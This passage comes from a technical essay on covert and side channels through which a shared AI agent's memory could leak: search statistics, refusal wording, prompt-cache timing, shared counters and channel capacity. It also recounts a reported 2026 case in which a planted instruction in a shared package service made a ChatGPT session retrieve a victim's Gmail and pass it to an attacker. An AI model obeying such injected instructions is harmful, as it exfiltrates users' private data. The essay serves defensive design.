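where n(A) is the number of items with audience A that contain the word. The software calculates N, and the average length of an item, in the same way. When Bob writes in private, it adds the project channel's counts to those from his own private conversation. If an explicit release gives an item more than one audience, the software has to make sure it counts the item only once.

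This takes more storage and some extra work for each search, which is trivial for the five audiences in the invented example but could be noticeable for a company with thousands of channels. Rankings also become less stable in small groups. In a channel with 20 notes, a second note containing a rare word lowers the word's weight from 2.57 to 2.05, or about 20%, compared with about 8% in the large index. An operator could instead take fixed weights from a public collection of text. These would not depend on anybody's memory, but they would work poorly for project names and other local terms.

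Searching by meaning doesn't use word counts, but it can have a similar problem. Large stores usually use approximate indexes, which save time by comparing the question with only part of the store. Items Bob isn't allowed to see can affect how the index arranges the rest, and therefore which permitted items it finds. Filtering can also make these indexes less reliable. Liu cites Chronis and colleagues, who found that it undermines the assumptions the indexes depend on to find the right items.

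### Missing entries and refusals

If a lookup replies "not found" when an entry doesn't exist and "not allowed" when the user can't see it, the second reply reveals that the entry exists. If Bob asked about Carol's budget and the agent said he wasn't allowed to see it, he would know that there was a figure. Liu's first system avoids this by replying "not found" in both cases. Its lookup function checks the audience before returning anything, so a programmer who calls it can't forget the check.

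The responses for a hidden entry and a missing one must match in more than their wording. Liu's graph search fetches an entry first and then drops it if the check fails, which may take slightly longer than finding nothing. Trying to create an entry can also reveal a hidden one. If Bob tries to add a contact named Carol and the software reports that the name is already in use, he learns that the contact exists even though the lookup hid it.

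Identical replies can mislead honest users. Somebody who should have access but doesn't, perhaps because of a mistake in a member list, will conclude that the information doesn't exist and won't ask for it. The software can record the true reason for each reply in a log that only Olga can read.

Refusals can also confirm a fact, and they are harder to make uniform because a language model writes them. Keeping f1 out of the prompt solves most of the problem, since the model then can't refuse because of f1. An operator can also have the agent decline all questions about colleagues' health, so that the decision to refuse depends on the question and not on what the memory contains. The agent will then also refuse some harmless questions.

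Shared limits and sequential numbering can also reveal activity. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a document about an early time-sharing system, describes a classic storage channel in which one process fills a system-wide table and another checks whether it is full. An agent could recreate this channel by setting a single limit on everyone's stored notes. If it also numbered all notes in order and Bob's were 412 and 415, he would know that someone else had saved two in between. Per-user limits and random identifiers would prevent these leaks.

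### Response times and prompt caches

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can start its reply. Many providers keep the results in a prompt cache and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, so the later reply starts sooner. When different people share a cache, a reply that starts quickly can show one of them that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

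Bob would find this difficult to exploit against Olga's agent. To test a guess about Alice's message, he would need the agent to build a prompt that matched hers word for word from the start through the end of the guess. If the software puts retrieved memory before the user's message, his prompt will usually differ from hers before his guess begins. He has a better chance if his message comes directly after the standard instructions, especially with short messages in a predictable form.

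A provider can prevent leaks between its customers by giving each account its own cache. That wouldn't separate Alice from Bob, because both of their requests come from Olga's account. Olga's software could solve this by starting every prompt with a secret random string that it uses for only one set of viewers. Prompts for different sets of viewers would then never begin with the same text. The provider would have to process the standard instructions again for each set, so caching would save Olga less time and money.

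Random delays are less effective. Suppose a cached beginning makes replies a tenth of a second faster, and other variation in response times has a standard deviation of one second. Bob could learn almost nothing from a single measurement, but by averaging about 1,100 he could tell the two cases apart with an error rate of 5%. Doubling the variation would quadruple the number of measurements he needed but would not close the channel. In practice, the cached text might expire before he finished.

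### The channel between ChatGPT accounts

Data can leak much faster when separate programs can write to the same service. Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published by Check Point Research on 8 September 2026, describes a hidden channel between different people's ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT runs code in containers. OpenAI had blocked containers belonging to different accounts from communicating with one another and from accessing the internet directly, but it let them all fetch the software they needed from one internal service.

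A container belonging to one ChatGPT account could add text to a software package's description, and a container belonging to another account could read it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers as comparing these descriptions to "a shared clipboard". In the researchers' demonstration, a planted instruction made the victim's session collect a hidden task, retrieve email from a connected Gmail account and pass it to the attacker's session. The victim had asked an ordinary question and got a normal answer. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only hint was a caption beside the reply, which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the email.

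OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports that the channel was already gone by the time Check Point completed its work. It was the second hidden channel out of ChatGPT's code containers that Check Point had found that year. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described the first, which led to the public internet.

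The September finding illustrates Lampson's rule that a confined program may call another program only if that program is trustworthy or also confined. OpenAI had confined the containers, but they all called a service that stored what one account wrote and showed it to another. In Lampson's terms, this was a storage channel, and it could carry the email itself without elaborate signalling.

Separate memories would not have prevented the leak, and an audience check on retrieval would have passed, because the victim's session retrieved the email from the victim's own account. A check on outgoing data could have stopped the leak, but only if it treated requests to the package service as a sink. Making the service read-only for containers, or giving each account its own copy, would have been more reliable. The attack also depended on a session following the attacker's instruction, so better resistance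 to prompt injection would have made it harder, but would have left the channel open.

To look for similar routes, an operator can list every service that agents for different people can both write to and read from, including logs, caches, package stores and queues. Lampson doubted that anyone could use a rigorous method to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Capacity and ordinary errors

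Designers can rarely close every channel, so they usually estimate how many bits per second each one can carry, then slow down the fastest. The US Department of Defense adopted this approach in its criteria for secure computers, first published in August 1983, according to *The Rainbow Books*. The Department considered rates above 100 bits per second high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepted rates below one bit per second in most settings, largely because removing slow channels could be very expensive.

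Suppose that each reply lets Bob guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, whichever answer is true. The capacity of this channel, in bits per reply, is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If p is 0.65, C is about 0.066 bits per reply. With a reply every ten seconds, the channel carries about 24 bits an hour, far below the old limit. But the month of Alice's leave is only 3.6 bits, so in the best case Bob could learn it from about 55 replies in nine minutes. A limit on bits per second makes sense for a machine that holds large files, but it is too loose for an agent whose secrets are short. A running total of bits for each person and item, or a limit on the number of questions, suits such secrets better.

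These channels still leak information far more slowly than an ordinary retrieval error. The sentence "Alice takes medical leave in March" has 34 characters, or 272 bits in the usual encoding. A search that ignores audiences can put the whole sentence into Bob's prompt at once, while sending it through the channel above would take more than 4,000 replies. An operator whose agent still makes such errors, or works from unreliable member lists, would gain almost nothing from disguising response times.

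The choice of remedy should depend on how much effort it takes as well as how fast the channel leaks. Giving the same "not found" reply for missing and restricted records takes little effort and is worthwhile even among friendly colleagues, because anyone can notice a difference in the replies by accident. Keeping word statistics separate is reasonable once the audience check works. Among friendly colleagues, Alice has little reason to worry that Bob will time a thousand replies.

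Carol's position is different because she is negotiating with Olga. If Olga's team had privately told the agent the lowest price it would accept, one reliable bit, such as whether that price was below 35,000, could be worth thousands to Carol's firm. She could also have her own agent ask the questions, so asking many of them would take her little effort. A company that hosts agents for many customers has to expect some of them to try this. A shared service that strangers can write to is a more urgent problem for the company than a small timing difference, because a single instruction written there can make an agent send out an entire mailbox.
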